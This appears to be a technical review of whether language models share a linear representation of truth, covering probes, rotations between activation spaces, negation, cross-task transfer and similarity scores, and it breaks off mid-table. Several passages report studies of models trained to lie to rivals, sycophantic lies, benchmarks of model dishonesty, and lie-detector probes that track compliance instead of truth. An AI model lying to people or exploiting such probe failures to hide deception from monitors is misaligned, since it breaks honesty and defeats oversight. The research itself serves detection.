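# Whether different language models represent truth in the same way

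## What it means for two models to share a representation of truth

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers have found that a simple classifier trained on these numbers can often predict whether the sentence is true. Most of this work examines a single model, so it leaves open whether the classifier relies on something that other models also have. "The same representation of truth" can mean several things, some much easier to show than others.

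### Activations, probes and truth directions

Current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, from about 16 in small models to 80 or more in large ones. Each token enters the stack as a vector, and each layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back. The running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the value of this sum for one token after one layer.

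To look for truth in a model's activations, a researcher needs statements that are indisputably true or false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran Meta's LLaMA-2 models on short statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and recorded the activation near the end of each one. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results to give the statement a score. The weights form a direction in the activation space. The simplest choice of weights is the mean difference, which is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. Other probes, such as logistic regression, usually give a different direction because they put less weight on directions along which statements with the same truth value vary a lot.

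The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked true statement scores above a randomly picked false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe ranks the statements almost perfectly in reverse.

Two imaginary models with only two numbers per activation are enough to show the difficulty.

| Statement | Label | Model A | Model B |
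|---|---|---|---|
| Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | true | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| The Spanish word "imaginar" means "to imagine". | true | (5, 3) | (−3, 5) |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | false | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | false | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |

Model B's activations are model A's rotated by a quarter turn. In model A, the true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 2), so the mean difference is (3, 0). Its dot products with the four activations are 9 and 15 for the true statements and 3 and 3 for the false ones, which gives an AUROC of 1. In model B, the mean difference is (0, 3), and the scores and AUROC are the same. But A's direction applied to B's activations gives −3 and −9 for the true statements and −3 and −9 for the false ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. The two truth directions are at right angles, and comparing them entry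 by entry would wrongly suggest that the models have nothing in common.

### Why the numbers cannot be compared directly

The comparison is often impossible with real models because their vectors differ in length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tests models including Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048 entries, and Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096. Mistral-7B's activations also have 4,096 entries, but its 700th entry has no reason to correspond to Llama's 700th.

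Two transformers can behave identically even though the activations in their residual streams differ by a rotation. Suppose a block computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where W_in and W_out are weight matrices and σ is a nonlinear function. For any rotation Q, we can replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out, and feed the block the rotated vector Qx. Since QᵀQ is the identity, the rotation cancels before it reaches σ, and the block returns Q F(x), the old output rotated. The whole model behaves as before if every block, and the matrices that read tokens in and out, are adjusted for the same rotation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this argument. It adds that LayerNorm, a common normalisation step, breaks the symmetry slightly because it subtracts the average of the entries, while the simpler RMSNorm preserves it.

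Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a small transformer at Anthropic and found that randomly rotating all the weights changed its test loss by less than retraining from a different random seed would. They also found that the axes of trained models are not entirely arbitrary, since a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the weights one coordinate at a time. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) repeats that attribution. These large coordinates help little in comparing models, because we cannot infer from an unusually large coordinate in Llama what the coordinate with the same number does in Mistral.

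The scale of activations also differs greatly between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how much activations vary within a class, averaged over the entries. They got about 0.01 for a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 for a Gemma model.

So a sensible comparison has to allow some change of coordinates first. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) calls two networks weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) takes one to the other, and strongly aligned if their individual axes match up to rescaling. It argues that the two notions coincide when the task is hard enough and adjacent layers are both weakly aligned. Weak alignment is the relevant notion for truth directions, and the quarter turn in the example above is less artificial than it looks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) mapped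 directions that promote particular words between language models of different families. In late layers, a pure rotation did as well as or better than an unrestricted linear map in 49 of 56 pairings. Truth directions may behave differently from these word directions.

### Four claims of increasing strength

Once a change of coordinates is allowed, "the models share a representation of truth" can mean any of the following.

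1. Decodability: in each model, some probe separates true statements from false ones.
2. Similar arrangement: statements that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.
3. Matching directions: a correspondence between the two activation spaces, learned without truth labels, takes one model's truth direction to the other's.
4. Same effect: the matched direction changes the second model's output as that model's own truth direction does.

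Decodability is a weak criterion for a shared representation, because each model gets its own probe. Sadeghi and Becker trained separate probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All three probes reached an AUROC of about 0.96 or more. Probes could score this well even if one model encoded truth itself and another encoded how often people repeat a claim.

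A more demanding criterion is that both models arrange statements similarly. Testing this doesn't require common coordinates, because it compares the distances between statements in one model with the distances between the same statements in the other. In the table, the first and third statements are 2 apart in both models, and the distances between all other pairs match too. If all distances in two real models matched exactly, a rotation or reflection plus a shift would map one model's activations onto the other's, including the truth direction. Distances in real models agree only roughly, and that agreement can come entirely from differences in the statements' topic and wording rather than their truth.

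The claim that directions match is the one specifically about truth. To test it, Sadeghi and Becker fitted affine maps between their three models on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, with no truth labels, and used the maps to transfer each model's probe to the others. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if a model's own probe scores 0.97, a transferred probe that keeps 85 percent of the distance from 0.5 scores about 0.90. Bakker and Louizos instead describe each activation by its angles to a fixed list of reference examples, which gives all models the same coordinates without fitting a map.

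A direction can match across models for detecting truth and still have no effect on a model's output, because the probe may rely on a by-product of truth that later layers ignore. Steering tests for an effect by adding the direction to the activations while the model runs. Marks and Tegmark did this within a single model, shifting the activations of false statements to see whether the model would then label them "TRUE". Between models, Sadeghi and Becker found that a carried mean difference achieved 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own. In 11 of 12 cases, that share was smaller than the share of detection performance the carried probe kept. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds they had fixed beforehand, so this is only a tendency in three models. Part of the loss may also come from the maps.

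Which claim holds matters to anyone building a monitor, a probe that watches a deployed model for false or dishonest output. Bakker and Louizos point out that a new model may require collecting labelled activations again, choosing a layer, then fitting and validating another probe. If truth is only decodable in each model, this work will succeed each time, but the designer still has to do it. Matching directions would let the designer skip most of it. For a designer who also wants to correct the model, it matters whether the directions have the same effect on output.

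### Why a map fitted on truth labels proves little

The claim that two models' truth directions match means little unless the map between the models is fitted without truth labels. Suppose a researcher has labelled statements for both models and computes the mean differences d_A and d_B. The matrix M = d_B d_Aᵀ / (d_Aᵀ d_A) then sends d_A exactly to d_B. Such a matrix exists for any two nonzero vectors, so the same formula would send A's truth direction to B's direction for "this sentence mentions a city". Testing on fresh statements does not help, because the mapped direction is B's own direction and generalises exactly as well as B's own probe. The test shows only that truth is decodable in B, which the researcher could have shown by using the labels to train a probe on B directly.

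Published comparisons rarely use labels this directly, but labels can still influence them indirectly. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) fitted a rotation between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to the weights of the two models' truth probes. The probes agreed better after the rotation, and the paper concludes that the models partly share a notion of truthfulness in different coordinates. Fitting a whole set of probes with a single rotation is a real constraint. However, the fitting procedure maximises this kind of agreement, so some improvement was to be expected regardless of what the models had in common.

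A map fitted without labels can still be trained on truth indirectly if the texts used to fit it vary in truth. The map is fitted to predict B's activations from A's, so if B's activations differ markedly between true and false statements, it has to predict that difference. This amounts to training a truth probe on A with B's activations in place of labels. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, where they took a direction for choosing correct answers and transferred it between 11 models. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred direction gave 77 percent of the improvement on TruthfulQA that the receiving model's own direction gave. Adding unlabelled questions paired with candidate answers to the fitting data raised this to 98 percent.

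The higher figure is more useful in practice, but the lower one is better evidence that a general correspondence between models happens to include truth. Armstrong and colleagues would object to treating the difference between the figures as a difference between the models. They show that a linear map cannot transfer a direction along which its training data never vary, so poor transfer from neutral text may reflect a lack of variation in that text. This seems right, and it means that good transfer through a map fitted on neutral text supports the claim that the correspondence includes truth, but poor transfer does not refute it.

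### Similarity and convergence

All four claims concern two models at one moment. Convergence is the claim that models become more alike as they grow or improve. A close match between a single pair of models is not evidence of convergence, because smaller or weaker models might match just as closely. Convergence can also be strong while even the largest models have little in common, if the smallest had almost nothing in common.

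*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality", even when they are trained with different data, objectives and media, such as images and text, and that larger scale and more varied tasks drive this convergence. The name refers to Plato's cave. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows on the wall, and the representation that models approach reflects the world outside.

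Their measurements concern the overall arrangement of inputs, not truth in particular, and the hypothesis does not directly imply a common truth direction. Two models might represent very similar relationships between things in the world and still represent falsehood differently, or one of them might not represent it at all. Armstrong and colleagues also found that maps between models do badly outside their training data. Their evidence therefore supports agreement within the kinds of text that the map's data cover, but not a broader claim of convergence.

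### Four labels that studies call truth

A comparison between models also depends on what the probe learned to predict, and researchers use "truth" for at least four different labels.

The narrowest sense of truth is the truth of a statement. Marks and Tegmark consider only declarative sentences, so they don't assign a truth value to "What country is Paris in? France". They also exclude cases in which a model follows an instruction to answer wrongly, which they count as compliance. This definition is useful for comparing models because each label depends only on the sentence, so the same labels apply to every model.

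If the label is whether a model's own answer is correct, it varies between models, since one will get a question right that another gets wrong. Sadeghi and Becker found only moderate agreement between their three models on which questions the models could not answer. Bakker and Louizos distinguish between the option a model is about to pick on a multiple-choice question and the option that is correct, either of which a probe might predict just before the model answers. Within a single model, their probes predicted the pick almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the correct option on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.89.

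Whether a model is being deceptive depends on what it believes, or on whatever functions as belief in it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that departs from the model's belief and aims to make the listener accept it. They estimate the belief from the model's answers to neutral questions. Under this definition, a model with a false belief can be honest and wrong. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate and, if anything, less honest. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant, even when the statement suits a character the model is playing. They tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on material in which truth conflicts with another property.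 In one test, for example, the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. Every probe failed at least one such test, and many tracked compliance or the likelihood of the text instead of truth.

Much work on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, labels responses by whether a source supports them. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) show in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* how this label can differ from factual correctness. Asked when the Eiffel Tower opened, a model might reply "in 1889, for the World's Fair". If the reference answer is only "1889", a strict test of support marks the reply as a hallucination, although all of it is true. The opposite error arises when the source is wrong and a false reply that agrees with it is marked as supported. *Grounding Probes* (2026) predicts this label using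 a separate observer model, which reads the source, the question and the finished response as plain text. The probe runs on the observer's activations and never uses those of the model that wrote the response. It can therefore be applied to any model's responses, but its success is no evidence that two models represent anything alike.

Two labels can also coincide throughout the training data, making it impossible to tell from that data which one a probe has learned. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model should tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same. On a Gemma model that had learned to deceive rivals, a probe trained only on ally conversations scored an AUROC of 0.006 for truth in rival conversations. It ranked those conversations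 almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would, so the low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though with about twice as many examples.

Such a mix-up can look like a difference between models. Jayabahu trained two versions of one Llama model on the game with different step and batch sizes. The first learned to lie to rivals, and the second learned to give them the same answer regardless of the bit. Probes trained on the ally conversations scored 0.056 on the first version and 0.815 on the second. But in both versions, a probe trained on allies and rivals together ranked every rival conversation correctly, so the gap between those two scores does not show that the versions represent truth differently.

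## How truth is represented inside a single model

Two models can have matching truth directions only if each model has a truth direction. If a model separates true from false along one direction for statements about cities and another for sums, a comparison with another model has to specify which direction is being compared. Otherwise, researchers who test different statements could reach opposite conclusions about the same two models. Studies of single models disagree about how many truth directions a model has, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the statements, layers and labels they used.

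### Negation and the second direction

Marks and Tegmark first made the case for a single truth direction. They built small datasets, each with one topic and one sentence template, such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words or comparisons between numbers. They then trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. In the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on number comparisons labelled the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy, even though the two datasets share very little vocabulary.

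They also checked whether the probes were merely separating probable text from improbable text. In statements without negation, truth and probability nearly coincide. Across the Spanish translations, truth correlated at 0.95 with the log probability that the largest model gave the statement, but in the negated versions the correlation was −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the statement false. A probe trained to tell likely endings from unlikely ones did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements, so probability alone cannot explain the truth probes' results.

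Results on negated statements also weakened the case for a single truth direction. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negated versions separated along the opposite one. The two directions were at right angles in deeper layers and aligned in still deeper ones. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a second feature, such as close association, could produce this pattern. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

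*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the model's activations. One direction in this subspace is general and separates true from false whatever the form of the sentence. The other depends on polarity, so true and false swap sides along it when the sentence is negated. A classifier built on the general direction detected simple lies with 95 percent accuracy.

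A little algebra shows why a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving aside everything else in the sentence, we can write the activation as

τ g + τ p n,

where g is the general direction and n the polarity-dependent one. The mean difference is 2(g + n) on affirmative statements and 2(g − n) on negated ones. A probe that uses the first therefore scores true negated statements above false ones by

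4 (g + n)·(g − n) = 4 (|g|² − |n|²).

The probe transfers to negated statements if g is longer than n, performs at chance on them if g and n are equally long, and ranks false ones above true ones if n is longer.

All three cases occur in a single model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance the general and polarity-dependent directions each explain at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.09. From layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 0.33. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one, and the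 probes transferred well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

That conclusion limits what "universal" can mean in the earlier title. Bürger and colleagues say in their talk slides that they call the representation universal because it can be found in multiple models. They are claiming that truth can be decoded from those models, with some additional structure, but not that a map between two models would take one model's general truth direction to the other's.

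The relative strength of the two directions can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose a perfect map has put models A and B into shared coordinates, with g along the first axis and n along the second in both. At the layers a researcher has chosen, g has length 1 and n has length 2 in A, and these lengths are swapped in B. Probes trained on affirmative statements point along (1, 2) in A and (2, 1) in B, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Despite this high similarity, A's probe performs at chance on B's negated statements, since (1, 2)·(2, −1) = 0, while B's own probe works. The probe fails only because the relative strength of g and n differs at the chosen layers, since the directions themselves are the same in both models. Training the probes on affirmative and negated statements together would largely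 avoid this.

### Whether every model has a consistent direction

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that some models have no consistent truth direction. In eight Llama models, they trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed to transfer on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics in the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

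Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes, because four kinds of probe gave similar results in the stronger models. But the choice of layer is another possible cause. They read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, and there the algebra predicts uncertain transfer. A deeper layer of the same model might well have succeeded on more topics. This explanation works less well for Llama-2-7B. When Bao and colleagues compared all of its layers, true and false statements were clearly separated on only one topic, the Spanish translations. So the smallest model may lack a general direction, while the intermediate results are weaker evidence about the models than they seem.

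Bao and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the same probes on its activations for statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 with the trained weights. The separation therefore comes from the model's training rather than from the probes.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how training on text could lead a model to represent truth linearly. The paper reproduces the effect in a one-layer transformer. In the training data, true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so a network that detects a false statement can better predict the text that follows. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true from false linearly. Pretrained language models showed a corresponding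 pattern. If this is the main mechanism, it gives a reason to expect truth to be decodable in many models trained on ordinary text, but it does not determine how many directions each model will use to represent truth or how those directions will relate to the model's other features.

### Different tasks, different directions

Changing the task affects truth directions more than adding a "not" does. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic word problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exception was a pair trained on two trivia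 sets, which had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

Some of these cosines are high for directions described as orthogonal. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 is therefore far above chance, although it may be too low for a probe to transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports smaller cosines between directions for grade-school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. Across five models of up to 8 billion parameters, no pair exceeds 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B none exceeds 0.10.

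Probes that work on simple statements can fail on harder ones about the same subject. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Boston is in the United States". These probes transferred to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but not to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Even training directly on the five-city statements gave an AUROC of only about 0.75, and performance dropped as soon as the list grew from two cities to three. Performance also dropped in arithmetic, where a probe trained on expressions with two operations reached about 0.65 on those with three. The model may not have computed whether these harder statements are true, in which case no choice of direction would help.

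The prompt also changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" The probes for the two formats had low cosine similarity, whereas probes for differently worded instructions were very similar to one another. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts with the question added, but not without it. Researchers who give two models different prompt formats could easily mistake this effect for a difference between the models.

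In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 11 models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained probes on correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA and obtained AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. When they restricted the probe to a few directions chosen using the labels, performance peaked at two to eight dimensions in every model and then fell. They interpret the similar number of dimensions as a structure that the models share, but a similar number doesn't show that the models represent truth in the same way. Two models can each use three dimensions for quite different purposes, and Cho and colleagues do not know what the individual dimensions encode. The peak also depends partly on the amount of labelled data, because with few examples each extra dimension makes it easier for a probe to fit noise.

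The probes transferred poorly between TruthfulQA and HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers to questions about a passage. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while one trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The directions for the two datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08. Exactly perpendicular directions would suggest scores near 0.5, but the lowest scores were well below that, so cosine similarity doesn't fully capture how the probes are related.

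### A better measure of similarity between probes

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain what it misses. Activations vary greatly along some directions and hardly at all along others. A probe's weights along a direction with almost no variation have little influence on its scores, yet they count in full towards the cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations on the test data:

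cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

Suppose that activations have only two entries, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they appear nearly opposite. Their cosine weighted by these variances is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The two probes rank most examples alike because the first entry dominates both scores.

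In Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues used this measure to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would perform on another. It explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. This is an impressive improvement, but it reveals less about truth than it may seem to, because the measure is equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and works well there, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores will usually work too. The prediction also requires labels from the test domain, because they are needed to train the second probe.

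Given this result, the low cosines in studies that report perpendicular directions are weak evidence alone that a model has separate notions of truth, because those studies used the ordinary cosine to compare probes. The probes' failure to transfer is better evidence, since it does not depend on the choice of measure.

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four. These probes all did badly on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a single model contains some truth directions that hold for every domain, some that hold for a few, and some that hold for only one.

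### What joint training can establish

A probe trained jointly on several domains can succeed on all of them even if the model has no general truth direction. Suppose that truth about cities varies along the first axis of the activation space, truth about sums varies along the second, and neither domain varies much along the other's axis. The probe (1, 1, 0) then works in both domains, although the model has two unrelated directions and training has only added them together. The probe performs at chance on a third domain where truth varies along the third axis. Azizian and colleagues found something similar when they trained a probe on all seven question sets at once. It performed about as well as a probe made by adding up the weights of the seven separate probes.

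A better test is to leave one dataset out of the training and see whether the probe works on it. Azizian and colleagues found large drops in performance when they did this. Even the best combination they found of the other six probes did worse than the target task's own probe. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and kept three kinds out of training. A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone had 82 percent accuracy there but only 54 percent on other datasets. A probe trained on the varied collection had about 70 percent accuracy on the unseen tasks. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since about ten examples from each dataset were enough.

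Cho and colleagues also tested on held-out datasets. The table gives AUROCs for six of their models. The last two columns are averages over three datasets: science exam questions, common-sense questions and claims to check against evidence.

| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested elsewhere | Trained on several datasets, tested on one left out |
|---|---|---|---|
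| GPT-2-Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Joint training restored much of the lost performance in the five larger models but little in GPT-2-Large. Size may not be the reason for this difference, because every model below one billion parameters in this study was a base model and every larger one had been trained to follow instructions. The averages exclude HaluEval, the dataset where transfer was worst, because its format differs so much from TruthfulQA's.

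Differences in labels may explain part of the conflict with Azizian and colleagues, who tested whether the model's own answer was right. Liu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues mostly supplied the wrong answers themselves. A model may well represent a supplied answer as false, but it often has no internal sign that its own answer is wrong. A probe for the model's own errors may therefore have to rely on signs of difficulty, which could plausibly differ between biology and arithmetic. If so, the evidence for many directions is partly evidence about confidence rather than the truth of statements. None of these studies compares the two labels on the same questions, so this remains a conjecture.

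Even the studies that best support a general truth direction do not show that it is unique. Liu and colleagues combined the outputs of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) from several layers, so their probe does not correspond to a direction at any one layer. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this gave five mutually perpendicular directions, each of which classified statements accurately across domains. Two researchers could therefore find general truth directions in the same model whose cosine similarity is zero. When comparing models, it makes more sense to match small subspaces than single vectors.

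### What a probe may detect instead of truth

A probe can also succeed by using a feature that merely correlates with truth, the simplest being the wording of the statements. To measure how well wording alone predicts truth, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the letters and words of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model's activations. Only probe accuracy above that of these classifiers is evidence that the model has computed anything further. The classifiers' accuracy was near chance on most of the datasets but 0.97 to 0.99 on the two number-comparison datasets, so the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on those two provides almost no evidence about the model.

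The evidence for transfer between datasets is much stronger by this standard. A wording classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 0.49 on the Spanish translations, while the published probes reached 0.97. Garg calculates that the probes achieved 0.94 of the possible improvement over the wording classifier, (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49). After training on affirmative and negated statements about cities, the wording classifier scored 0.50 on negated translations, and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. The central finding of Marks and Tegmark therefore still holds. Comparisons between models need the same check because the wording is identical for every model. Two probes that both rely on wording will agree closely even if the models represent truth differently, or not at all.

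Steering a model does not always show which feature a probe has found. Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2-13B towards calling false translations "TRUE" and scored each direction, with 1 meaning that the model did so as confidently as it does for true statements. The best truth direction scored 0.85. The mean difference between the model's activations on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though it predicts truth poorly across their datasets. They suggest this may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the translations.

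The expected answer is harder to rule out because it is often also the true answer. In one of their datasets, Ying and colleagues asked models to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations and counted as a lie. Probes trained on this label scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. Much of that result comes from the label itself, under which true statements count as dishonest.

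Jayabahu's game of truth to allies and lies to rivals makes it possible to work out exactly what follows from such a coincidence. Let t be the secret bit and a the prescribed answer. In conversations with allies a = t, so a researcher who trains one probe for truth and another for the prescribed answer gives both the same examples and the same labels, and gets the same probe twice. In conversations with rivals a = 1 − t. The AUROC for the prescribed answer is the chance that a conversation with a = 1 outscores one with a = 0. These are the conversations with t = 0 and t = 1 respectively, so

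AUROC for a = 1 − AUROC for t.

The two values must add up to 1, whatever the model does. A probe that perfectly follows the prescribed answer therefore scores 0 for truth on rivals. But the labels don't force the probe to follow that answer, and one that follows the truth would score 1.

The algebra for negation suggests why a probe might invert. Suppose the model represents the truth along one direction and the prescribed answer along another. The two directions add up for allies and oppose each other for rivals, just as the general and polarity-dependent directions do for affirmative and negated statements. A mean-difference probe trained on allies would then invert on rivals if the prescribed answer had the longer vector. This may be why the inversion did not appear in the Llama model that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, since that model had little need for the prescribed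 answer. A Mistral model that behaved the same way scored 0.969. However, Jayabahu did not measure the lengths of the two vectors. Neither the rate of deception nor the model's confidence in its answers accounted for the scores across all the models tested.

Retraining a probe can change its results even when the model's weights stay the same. Jayabahu gave one Llama-3.1-8B model 14 variants of its instructions and trained a new ally-only probe for each. On rival conversations, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on one reference prompt and then left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. With one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, though both were perfect on held-out allies. Researchers comparing models usually train a separate probe for each, so their results can have the same problem.

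### Whether a shared failure is evidence of shared structure

If probes on several models fail in the same way, the strength of the evidence that the models represent truth in the same way depends on the kind of failure. Performance at chance is weak evidence, because any two unrelated directions can produce it. Azizian and colleagues find poor transfer from trivia to mathematics in three models, but the cause may differ between models.

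In Jayabahu's game, probes trained on allies scored 0.056 or less on rivals in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that had learned to deceive. Such a consistent inversion across three model families is very unlikely to be an accident. Each of these models must have some feature that correlates positively with truth in one context and negatively in the other, and the probe must rely mainly on that feature.

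But that feature need not lie in matching directions across models. Any model that plays the game well has to work out its answer before giving it, and Jayabahu's probes use the activation just before the model answers. The ally-only training data therefore allow the same confusion in every model. Within each model, the inversion requires the vector for the prescribed answer to be longer than the vector for truth. This would remain true if we rotated one model's activations at random, or if no map learned from neutral text took one model's vectors to the other's.

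The Llama results are also evidence against the inversion being a property of a model family. Two versions trained from the same base model fell on opposite sides of 0.5, while models from different families fell on the same side. Behaviour in the game seems to matter more than family. A stronger test of shared structure would check whether, among statements with the same truth value, the probes on both models give unusually high or low scores to the same ones. The truth label could not produce such agreement, although shared wording still could.

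## Comparing whole activation spaces

Similarity scores measure how similarly two models arrange a set of inputs in their activation spaces, without using truth labels. A researcher gives both models the same inputs and records one activation per input from each model. For each model, the researcher then makes a table of how close every pair of activations is, and the score measures how well the two tables agree. Each table has one row and one column per input, so the tables can be compared even if the two models' activations differ in length.

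### Three scores worked out by hand

This example uses the four statements from the earlier one and two new imaginary models. Model C has two numbers per activation and model D has three.

| | Statement | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | (3, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | The Spanish word "imaginar" means "to imagine". | (1, 1) | (1, −1, 1) |
| 3 | The city of Baghdad is in China. | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
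| 4 | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | (−3, −2) | (−2, −1, −2) |

Every entry averages zero over the four statements. With real activations, the researcher usually has to subtract each entry's average first, a step called centring. The next table gives the squared distance and the dot product for each pair of statements, with the rank of the distance in brackets.

| Pair | Distance in C | Distance in D | Dot product in C | Dot product in D |
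|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 (2) | 6 (1) | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 17 (4) | 10 (3) | −3 | −1 |
| 1 and 4 | 40 (6) | 24 (6) | −9 | −5 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 (1) | 8 (2) | 0 | −1 |
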